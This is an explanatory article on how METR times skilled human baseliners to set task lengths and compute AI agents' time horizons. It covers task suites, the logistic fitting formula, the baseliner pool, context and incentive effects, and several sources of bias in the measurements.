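# How human completion times are measured for AI agent tasks

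## What is a human baseline time, and what is it used for?

A human baseline time is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task that evaluators also give to an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, edit files and respond to the results over many steps. Human baseline time has become a common measure of how hard a task is for an agent, mostly through the work of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. METR reports a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is roughly the human completion time for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

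METR has used human baseline times to chart AI progress since 2019, and found that horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when agents might do a month of human work unaided. Each point on the chart relies on people who were hired or assigned to do the same tasks while being timed. These people are called *baseliners*, and one timed try by one baseliner at one task is a *baseline attempt*, whether or not it succeeds.

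### What a task consists of

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Each task in the paper has written instructions, usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long. Most tasks also come with starting files, such as code, data or documentation. A scoring program checks the result and returns a score from 0 to 1, though many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For tasks that allow partial scores, the evaluators choose a *success threshold*, the minimum score that counts as a success. The same threshold applies to people and agents.

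Automatic scoring makes it practical to run dozens of models on the same tasks, but it excludes a lot of ordinary work, such as writing short stories, because no program can reliably judge the quality of the result. Kwa and colleagues list other differences from real jobs: their tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt.

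A task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR's results web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

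### Why human time?

AI systems are usually measured by the share of a benchmark's questions they answer correctly. Once models get nearly all of them right, researchers build a harder benchmark, but a score of 60% on the new one isn't comparable to 60% on the old one. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein described the time-horizon project as an attempt to supply the missing vertical axis. Human completion time puts a three-second question and a research problem that takes a working day on the same scale, so researchers can use it to compare models that have almost no benchmark in common. On that scale, Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 (2019) a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) a horizon of 110 minutes.

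The usefulness of human baseline times depends on agents failing more often on tasks that take people longer, which they generally do. Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success rate on each task declined steadily with the logarithm of the human time. The R² was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that human time accounted for all the variation.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected to Rein that timing only people who already have a skill ignores the years they spent acquiring it. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, yet most people would call the differential equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already answer science questions that few people can answer, but they still struggle with errands that need many steps in a row, so a scale based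 on rare knowledge would miss the weakness that interests him. He thought human time might track something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative.

A task's human time depends on the background of the people doing it. Rein's example was a short script to process a table of data, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30 minutes.

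### The tasks METR uses

A *task suite* is the set of tasks on which evaluators score agents. METR's first, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections.

The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these because its other tasks start at about a minute, which is too long to distinguish early models from one another.

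HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The tasks take people from about a minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the baseliner or agent gets example files in two data formats and has to work out the rules for converting one to the other, then write a program that applies them.

The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), a set of open-ended machine learning problems. One task is to restore as much performance as possible to a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, have been scrambled. Because such problems have no natural finish, METR gave baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could. It then assigned every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and set the success threshold at the average score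 of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

### From attempts to a published number

For most other tasks, the route from a person at a keyboard to a model's time horizon has five steps:

1. Baseliners attempt the tasks and METR records how long each attempt takes. TH1 drew on just over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
2. METR sets aside the failed attempts, which leaves 522.
3. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
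4. That mean becomes the *task length*, the human time assigned to the task. Where METR has no usable successful attempt, it substitutes an estimate, as it did for 21 HCAST tasks in TH1.
5. METR runs each agent on each task several times, fits a curve to its successes and failures by task length, and reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The geometric mean in step 3 is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to a time. For two times, it is the square root of their product. If one baseliner finishes in 30 minutes and another in 120, the product is 3,600 and the geometric mean is 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 75. METR prefers the geometric mean because it gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt.

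The result of step 5 is the *50% time horizon*: the task length at which the fitted curve predicts that an agent succeeds half the time. The curve is a logistic one, which Kwa and colleagues adapted from the statistics of human testing:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task, and t is the task length, which comes from the baseliners' times. The parameters h and β are fitted to the agent's results, where h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply its probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

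When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the bracket is zero. Since e^0 is 1, p is then 1/(1 + 1), or one half, for any β, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

With natural logarithms, the same formula can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to calculate with. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has a predicted chance of success of two thirds on a 30-minute task and one third on a two-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real models are similar. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

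### Why the human times matter so much

The second version of the formula contains t and h only as a ratio. If every baseliner had worked at half the speed, every task length would have doubled, but the agents' successes and failures would have been the same. The curve would fit those results equally well if every h also doubled. A model with a published horizon of one hour would therefore have a horizon of two hours, with the same results on every task.

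The *doubling time*, the calendar time in which the best models' horizon doubles, would not change, because the horizons of old and new models would all rise by the same factor. It would change if the error depended on task length. If METR's figures were about right for short tasks but too low for long ones, the newest models' horizons would be underestimated most, because they fall among the long tasks, and progress would look slower than it is.

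METR's standard fit treats each task length as exactly known, even when it rests on very few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to test how errors in these lengths would affect the results. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between baseliners would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

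The formula also assumes that multiplying the human time by ten makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. Between human times of about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones, but elsewhere the assumption holds fairly well. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew by a factor of ten.

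### What a time horizon does not tell you

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time baseliners take, not the time the agent works, and they describe how hard the task is. The agent's running time depends on the model, the scaffold and the computers that serve the model, so METR does not report exact figures. It says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

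A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite.

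### How the suite has changed

The suite has changed twice since 2025. For TH1.1, released in early 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept and gave 26 of those new human times. The update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, though METR also changed the software that runs the agents and attributes a small part of such shifts to the new software.

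METR added tasks mainly because few of the existing ones were still too hard for the best models. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31 in TH1.1. Long tasks are expensive to time, however, so METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

Even the larger suite soon became inadequate. METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

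TH2 followed in November 2026 with the capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

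## Who are the people timed, and whose working speed do they represent?

Longer baseliner times give a model a longer time horizon, so it matters who the baseliners are. METR looks for people who might plausibly meet each task at work and who have reasonable expertise in the area. Rein said on AXRP that people picked off the street wouldn't give very useful times, because they don't do tasks like these in the real world.

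### The pool

For tasks longer than about a minute, the people timed are contractors. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. The software engineers have more experience than the other two groups. Most of the contractors attended a university ranked in the world's top 100.

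METR recruited the people it timed on HCAST and used the same pool for RE-Bench. Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*, which quotes the HCAST paper, notes that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from a top-100 university. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each.

METR timed its own employees on the SWAA tasks, which take only seconds. It collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in-the-blank question. It started with 71 questions and dropped those that more than one employee got wrong, which left 66. Employees also work through longer tasks to confirm that the tasks can be done, but METR excludes those attempts from the baseline data.

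TH1.1 relies on the same people because all its new tasks came from HCAST (METR, 2026). Nearly all the times METR has measured for tasks longer than a minute come from this one group of contractors.

Witkin considers the group far too small and too biased to support claims about how long tasks take "humans", or even software engineers. He counts about three successful attempts per task, all by people from one social network. He is right that nobody can generalize from such a group to all software engineers. But METR needs to time competent people who would do this kind of work, not the average engineer, and a professional network is a reasonable place to find them. It is a bigger problem that nobody knows how METR's contacts compare with other competent people, and the number of graduates from top universities suggests that they aren't typical. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025)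 argue more broadly that comparisons between people and models in AI evaluation mean little unless researchers collect human baselines more rigorously and report them more openly.

### Matching people to tasks

METR tries to give baseliners tasks in their own field. It expects that someone with a few years of professional experience in the relevant area could solve most HCAST tasks. But the fields are broad. For example, one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, which many experienced software engineers have never done.

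The HCAST paper, as Witkin quotes it, acknowledges that baseliners sometimes got tasks "only loosely aligned" with their expertise. Kwa and colleagues also call the matching imperfect and say that baseliners' skills vary significantly. They watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). Someone who had set up port forwarding the week before would have finished sooner. But professionals also look things up in their ordinary jobs, so not all of that time should be counted as error.

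METR averages only successful times, so a baseliner who is badly matched to a task and gives up is not counted. If they struggle but finish, their long time is counted. This makes the estimated task length longer than a specialist's time would, which in turn raises time horizons.

In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts by baseliners fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. That spread covers everything that makes one attempt slower than another, including luck, general ability and familiarity with the subject. Kwa and colleagues found that their results were largely unaffected when they used only baseliners whose abilities they were very confident in.

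### Context and skill

Baseliners differ from the people who would normally do a job in two respects, and the two pull in opposite directions.

The people timed lack context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use to do a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. Their example is the maintainer of a software package, the person responsible for its code. When a bug appears, the maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs and know where in the code to look. The maintainer also knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally talented outsider has to work all this out, which makes baseline times longer.

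Baseliners are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes their times shorter. But one of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR, nine months after publication, that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the baseliners.

In RE-Bench, the task length is fixed, and the baseliners' skill instead affects the success threshold, which is their average score. Better baseliners raise this threshold, so an agent succeeds less often and its horizon still falls.

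METR limits the effect of context by choosing tasks that need little of it. Its results page says that its task lengths probably still overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals know much more about their day-to-day work than a baseliner knows about a task. This implies that METR thinks missing context slows baseliners more than their extra skill speeds them up. There is some evidence on the size of the context effect, but for skill, Kwa and colleagues say only that they expect their baseliners to be well above average.

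### METR's internal pull-request experiment

The most direct evidence on context comes from METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (written reports of bugs or requests for changes) from an internal repository. These were real work that METR's staff had to do, and the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks.

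The repository's maintainers were timed on their work, and outside baseliners attempted the same work. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1, also attempted every task, usually five times each.

Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a pull request (a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging). A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws but was still fit to merge, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. The researchers also tried using contractors as graders, but the contractors were much less consistent. Scores from different maintainers had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors.

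| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: fix a crash in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| Issue 8: correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 14 |
| Issue 11: add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |
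| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | none | – | – |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | – | – |

The often-repeated finding that contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers comes from four pairs of times. In one pair, the contractor and the maintainer worked on slightly different versions of the task. In another, the contractor's solution wasn't good enough to merge, so the recorded time of 113 minutes is less than a finished job would have taken.

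The ratios vary a lot, but the differences are fairly steady, with the contractor taking between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer in all four cases. That is what one would expect if an outsider needs about an hour to learn the repository, whatever the job. If the same were true of longer jobs, a contractor would need about 16 times as long as a maintainer for a five-minute fix but only about a quarter longer for a five-hour one.

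Four cases are too few to establish this, particularly as the maintainer took five minutes in three of them. An outsider may also have to learn more of the code for bigger jobs. The 235-minute job would have been a good test, but it has no contractor time.

The experiment also gives some idea of whose time better predicts what models can do. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models' results were reasonably consistent with contractor times and worse than maintainer times would predict. The logistic formula gives a sense of the gap. The three models had time horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. With β set to 1, the formula gives these average predictions for the four tasks that have both times:

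| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The actual scores include partial marks, so they aren't quite success rates, but the predictions based on contractors' times are clearly closer to them for all three models. The contractors' times are much less useful for predicting which tasks a model can do. All four tasks took contractors between 69 and 113 minutes, so the formula gives a model a similar chance on each, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on every run of one task and zero on every run of two others.

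The most striking case is issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten files. It was the easiest task for maintainers, who needed less than five minutes, but the contractor took more than an hour and a half. No model completed it in about 30 runs.

Models and contractors seemed to struggle for different reasons. According to Kwa and colleagues, contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques, and had to find out what a particular data-management program was or remind themselves how bootstrapping works. The models had this technical knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. So the contractors' times may have predicted the models' average results partly by coincidence. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the maintainers had more technical knowledge than the contractors as well as more context.

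Witkin treats the experiment as near-certain proof that METR's baselines, and therefore its time horizons, are too high. He argues that if a model completes a task that takes a baseliner five hours but would take an engineer with more relevant expertise only one, the five-hour figure is a misleading measure of how much engineering work the model could replace. He is probably right about the direction, which METR accepts, but the factor of 5 to 18 shouldn't be applied to the whole suite. The internal issues were ordinary maintenance, where knowing the code is a large part of the job, whereas METR designs its suite so that the instructions and files contain most of what a person needs. Some of the gap must remain, but it can't be measured by timing maintainers, because self-contained tasks don't have any.

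### The SWE-bench Verified check

A second, equally small comparison involves SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and chose one of four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

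To calculate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues converted each range to a single number, the geometric mean of its two ends. One to four hours becomes two hours. Under 15 minutes becomes 3.9 minutes, which corresponds to a range of one to 15 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues then had their own baseliners make seven attempts at six of the tasks. Four of the tasks were labeled "under 15 minutes", but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9 minutes. The other two tasks were labeled "one to four hours" and took between two and three hours, with an average of 131.6 minutes against an assumed 120. The baseliners didn't attempt any tasks from the other two time ranges.

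This fits the pattern in METR's own repository. Someone who already knows the code can skip learning it, which takes up most of a ten-minute fix but a small part of a three-hour one.

An error that affects only the short tasks distorts the trend in models' time horizons as well as their level. Weaker models succeed mainly on easy tasks. If the labels for those tasks are an eighth of the time a contractor needs, the weaker models' horizons come out much too short. Stronger models' horizons depend more on the longer tasks, where the labels seem to be about right. The trend from weak to strong models would then start too low and climb too steeply.

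The published figures follow that pattern. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) had horizons of 8.6 and 1.2 minutes. o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes, than on METR's tasks, at 39. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of around 70 days from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days from METR's suite for models released in 2024.

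They think the labels are a likely reason for the difference. The two weakest models' horizons differ by a factor of seven to eight, surprisingly close to the factor of eight between the labels and the baseliners' times. But this comparison rests on four short tasks whose times ranged from 8 to 84 minutes. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work, which may explain some of the gap.

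If the explanation is correct, switching from outsiders' times to insiders' times would shorten the times for short tasks by a larger factor than those for long ones, making progress look faster. The explanation might also help account for Fithian's finding that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. If baseliners spend much of that time getting oriented, a 20-minute task may contain only a little more real work than a five-minute one. This is a guess, since other explanations also fit Fithian's result.

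### When stronger people get the harder tasks

With about four attempts each, few baseliners can have worked through the whole range of tasks from minutes to days. The people who timed the short tasks may therefore be faster or slower than the people who timed the long ones. A simple formula shows why this matters:

t = D / s

Here t is the measured task length, D is the time a typical member of the pool would need, and s is the speed of the people who actually did the task, relative to that typical member. The choice of people changes only the unit if s is the same for every task, but it distorts the scale if s depends on the length of the task.

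If METR timed faster workers on its longer tasks, AI progress would look slower than it is. Suppose a typical baseliner would need 10 minutes for one task and 10 hours for another, which is 60 times as long. If a typical baseliner does the short task and someone twice as fast does the long one, the measured times are 10 minutes and five hours, and the long task appears only 30 times as long. An hour near the top of the scale then represents twice as much work as an hour near the bottom.

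The people timed on harder tasks could plausibly be more capable than those timed on easier ones. Long attempts are expensive, so it would be natural to offer the hardest tasks to the people most likely to finish them. Baseliners also seem to have some choice of tasks, since METR mentions tasks that have no measured time because nobody chose to do them. More capable baseliners may be more willing to take on difficult tasks. Counting only successful attempts has a similar effect, because the people who finish a hard task are likely to be better than those who don't.

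Witkin suspects an error in the opposite direction. He thinks the pool has too few specialists, who would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. The measured times for long tasks would then be too long, making progress look faster than it is. He offers this as a possibility and has no times from specialists to support it. Both errors could be present, and it isn't clear which is larger.

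METR's employees timed the tasks of up to 30 seconds, and contractors timed the rest. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models' success rates jump at exactly this boundary. The change of people may contribute to the jump, but the tasks also change there from single questions to small projects, so the jump is weak evidence that the two groups work at different speeds.

To measure the problem directly, a researcher would need to know who made each attempt. When one person has done both a short and a long task, and other people have done one or the other, the researcher can estimate each person's speed separately from each task's length. With only four attempts per person, the estimates would be rough, but they could show whether faster people tended to get longer tasks. ErnestScribbler called this the only bias that might change the doubling time and that the reanalysis couldn't test, and asked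 METR for the data.

METR's figure for the spread between attempts can't show whether long tasks tended to go to faster people. METR models each baseliner's deviation as independent random noise with the same spread for every task. Such errors partly cancel when several people do the same task, and again across a large suite, but a consistent tendency to give long tasks to faster people would bias the results however many attempts METR collected.

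### What "human expert time" means in practice

METR describes its task lengths as the time a human expert takes, but it also advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor. Such a *low-context worker* has the relevant skills but no prior knowledge of the project. This describes the baseliners fairly well, except that they are probably more capable than most new hires.

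The difference can be large for an organization that already employs people who know the code. In the internal pull-request experiment, maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each submission, and three of the six tasks took them five minutes each to do. An agent that solved one of those three perfectly would have saved the maintainer a few minutes at most, even though a contractor needed more than an hour for the same task.

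Baseliners' times are a better guide when nobody has the context, for example at the start of a new project or when a company would otherwise hire a freelancer. The distinction should also matter less as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees take roughly a month to settle in and become productive, so someone working on a month-long task would pick up much of the missing context while doing it. TH1 and TH1.1 can't test this, because neither has a task longer than 30 hours.

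## How is an attempt run, paid and timed?

A baseliner's time depends partly on which tools they may use, what METR pays them for and when the clock runs. TH1 used different rules on these points for each of its three collections of tasks. The HCAST rules matter most because nearly all the measured times longer than a minute come from HCAST.

### An HCAST attempt from start to finish

New baseliners start with a qualification task, which also introduces them to METR's setup. They connect to a METR server and work in the same computing environment as the agents, on an open-source platform called Vivaria. They generally get the same instructions as the agents. Typing commands and editing text is enough to solve any of the tasks, but baseliners can connect their own code editor.

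METR gives each baseliner a target score, which is also the success threshold for agents, and asks them to reach it as quickly as possible. It records their screen and audio, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating.

METR's written instructions to baseliners ban AI tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, along with Wolfram Alpha and any online service that requires an account. Kwa and colleagues threw out attempts in which someone used a banned AI tool. Baseliners may use a search engine and read sites such as the programming forum Stack Overflow, even when the task's own instructions forbid using the internet. On tasks that forbid it, people may finish sooner than they would under the agents' rules.

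The attempt ends when the baseliner submits an answer or gives up. METR designed the tasks so that few mistakes can ruin an attempt, partly because this makes the tasks cheaper to time. Submitting too early is one of those mistakes.

The recorded time includes reading the instructions and finding out how to submit, as well as the work itself. Technical trouble can add to it, and METR warned baseliners that connecting a code editor for the first time could take about 20 minutes. The HCAST paper examined 19 attempts at one qualification task and found that setup problems took nine minutes on average, while the whole task took about 72. It found few such problems once people were used to the system.

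METR paid for up to eight hours on a task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that attempts were, for the most part, effectively cut off at that point.

### What the pay rewards

Baseliners earned a bonus for completing a task and another for completing it faster than other baseliners. One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, said baselining cost more than $150,000. If that covers all 2,529 hours in TH1, it comes to about $60 an hour.

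METR has good reason to pay a bonus for speed, because contractors paid only by the hour have little incentive to hurry and may take longer than the task requires. But the bonus may also make them work faster than they would in an ordinary job, where they don't compete with others to finish the same task. That would lower the models' time horizons.

Kwa and colleagues say that their payment scheme, which included bonuses, encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

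A baseliner has spent two hours on a hard task and thinks that another six would give a 40% chance of success. The bonus for success is $600. Another task would take two hours, with an 80% chance of success and a bonus of $200. Hourly pay is the same for both, so the choice depends on the expected bonus per hour:

- Staying: 0.4 × $600 ÷ 6 hours = $40 an hour
- Moving on: 0.8 × $200 ÷ 2 hours = $80 an hour

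The baseliner does better by leaving the hard task. Both bonuses come to $100 per hour of remaining work, but the baseliner is less likely to earn the one for the hard task. The two hours already spent make no difference, because the baseliner can't get them back.

The same reasoning can favor submitting an answer without checking it further. If the baseliner on the easier task has an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and another hour of checking would raise that to 80%, the hour adds 0.2 × $200, or $40, to the expected bonus, while moving on to a similar task would be worth $80 an hour. Checking also makes it harder to win the bonus for speed. If the unchecked answer turns out to be right, METR records a shorter time than a careful worker would have needed.

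METR accepted these incentives because it wanted to collect as many successful times as possible. Someone who stays stuck for six hours costs a lot and may never produce a usable time. A flat hourly rate would remove the financial reason to abandon a hard task, but also the reason to hurry. Agents don't face this choice because they can't earn more by switching tasks. Some human failures therefore reflect the pay scheme rather than the difficulty of the task, which is one reason METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages.

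### Timing tasks that take seconds

METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each recorded time. That is negligible for an hour-long task, but an extra ten seconds would make a two-second question appear to take 12 seconds. GPT-2's horizon was only two seconds, so METR couldn't have measured it this way.

For the SWAA tasks, METR built a web app with a more accurate timer. Its employees read the general instructions before the clock started. The clock ran while they read the question and stopped as soon as they chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions they had one try, so they couldn't click through the options until one worked. On fill-in-the-blank questions they could keep trying until they got the answer or skipped the question. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, so giving up has little effect on these times.

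The SWAA times therefore exclude time spent reading the general instructions, while the HCAST times include all the reading a baseliner has to do. The difference matters most for the shortest HCAST tasks.

### How reading time distorts short tasks

Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answer.

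If the overhead were the same for every task, the measured time would be:

t = a + w

Here t is the measured time, a is the overhead and w is the time spent on the work. With an overhead of five minutes, the results would be:

| Time spent on the work | Measured time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 105 minutes |

The amount of work grows tenfold with each row, but the measured time grows only 2.5-fold between the first two rows and sevenfold between the last two. The overhead shrinks the relative differences between the measured times of short tasks but hardly affects those of long ones.

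This would make some of the progress in AI look slower than it was. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and o3 had one of 110 minutes, almost 13 times as long. Subtracting five minutes from each gives 3.6 and 105 minutes, which makes o3's horizon about 29 times as long. This is only a rough illustration, since a proper correction would adjust the task lengths and refit the curves. The effect on the whole trend since 2019 should be much smaller, because GPT-2's horizon is based on SWAA tasks, whose times leave out most of the overhead, and subtracting five minutes makes little difference to o3's.

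The overhead varies a lot between tasks. A 12-minute task that is 75% reading would contain three minutes of work, less than the four and a half minutes in a six-minute task that is 25% reading. Kwa and colleagues accept that their times for short tasks may be hard to interpret for this reason.

Variation of this kind could help explain why Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but only if differences in reading time hide much of the difference in actual work. A fixed overhead could not explain the finding. In the table, the work grows tenfold while the measured time rises only from six to 15 minutes, so difficulty for AI should climb steeply over that range. The recordings could supply the separate reading and working times for each task that are needed to test this explanation.

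People spent more than a quarter of the total time looking up things they had forgotten. If that share is similar for short and long tasks, the lookups lengthen all of them by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

### Fixing the time and measuring the score

RE-Bench avoids having to decide when an open-ended task is finished, because METR fixed the time at eight hours and measured the score. METR offered incentives similar to HCAST's but set no target score, so a person making slow progress could still produce a useful result, whereas on HCAST they might only have failed.

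RE-Bench's eight-hour task length also has a different meaning from HCAST's task lengths, which are based only on attempts that reached the target. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of the people who worked for the full eight hours, so some of them must have scored below it. If their scores were spread evenly around that average, about half of them would have failed by the rule that METR applies to agents.

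RE-Bench also allowed baseliners to use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised the human scores. *WeirdML time horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, argues that people with AI help would finish faster, which would lower METR's horizons. AI help would lower horizons on RE-Bench too, but because the task length is fixed, it would do so by raising the success threshold, as more skilled baseliners would.

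The size of this effect depends on which AI tools people have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot study in which participants tried to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. One RE-Bench task has the same goal. The researchers randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If METR set the RE-Bench threshold again with people using today's models, it would probably be higher, and any given agent would look weaker.

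### Why it has become harder to time people without AI

The main argument for banning AI tools from human baselines is that human times would otherwise shrink whenever a better model came out. An agent scored against times from 2026 would then get a shorter horizon than the same agent scored against times from 2024, even with identical results on every task.

The ban on AI has become harder to maintain as professionals have come to rely on it. The best evidence comes from METR's research on developer productivity, which is separate from its task baselines. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes a trial that began in August 2025. The 57 participants were experienced open-source developers who submitted tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the participants recorded how long it took. The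 tasks done without AI resemble baselining, because they also require skilled people to do timed work without it.

Many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks lower pay contributed, since it paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study. The lower rate is close to the about $60 an hour that baselining appears to have cost for TH1.

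Baselining avoids part of this problem because METR chooses the tasks, so nobody can hold back their own. But baseliners can still refuse or abandon a task, and the jobs that AI would shorten most may be the ones they least want to do by hand. The people who agree to work without AI may also be unusual. They could be especially good at unaided programming, which would shorten the measured times, or they may normally work with agents and have become slower without them, which would lengthen the times.

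Either change could distort the trend if METR times new, longer tasks today and keeps older times for the short ones. If people have become slower without AI, the long tasks would take them more time than in 2024, and recent progress would look faster than it was. The trial doesn't compare developers' unaided speed from one year to the next, so it can't show whether this has happened.

Letting people use AI creates a different problem, because it is unclear what to time. Some developers told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long the original task took. If someone spends five minutes instructing an agent, leaves it running for 50 minutes and then checks the result for ten, the task takes 65 minutes by the clock but only 15 minutes of the person's attention. Either figure could reasonably be called the completion time. METR's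 *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method "now unreliable", citing both the developers' reluctance to work without AI and their use of agents on several tasks at once.

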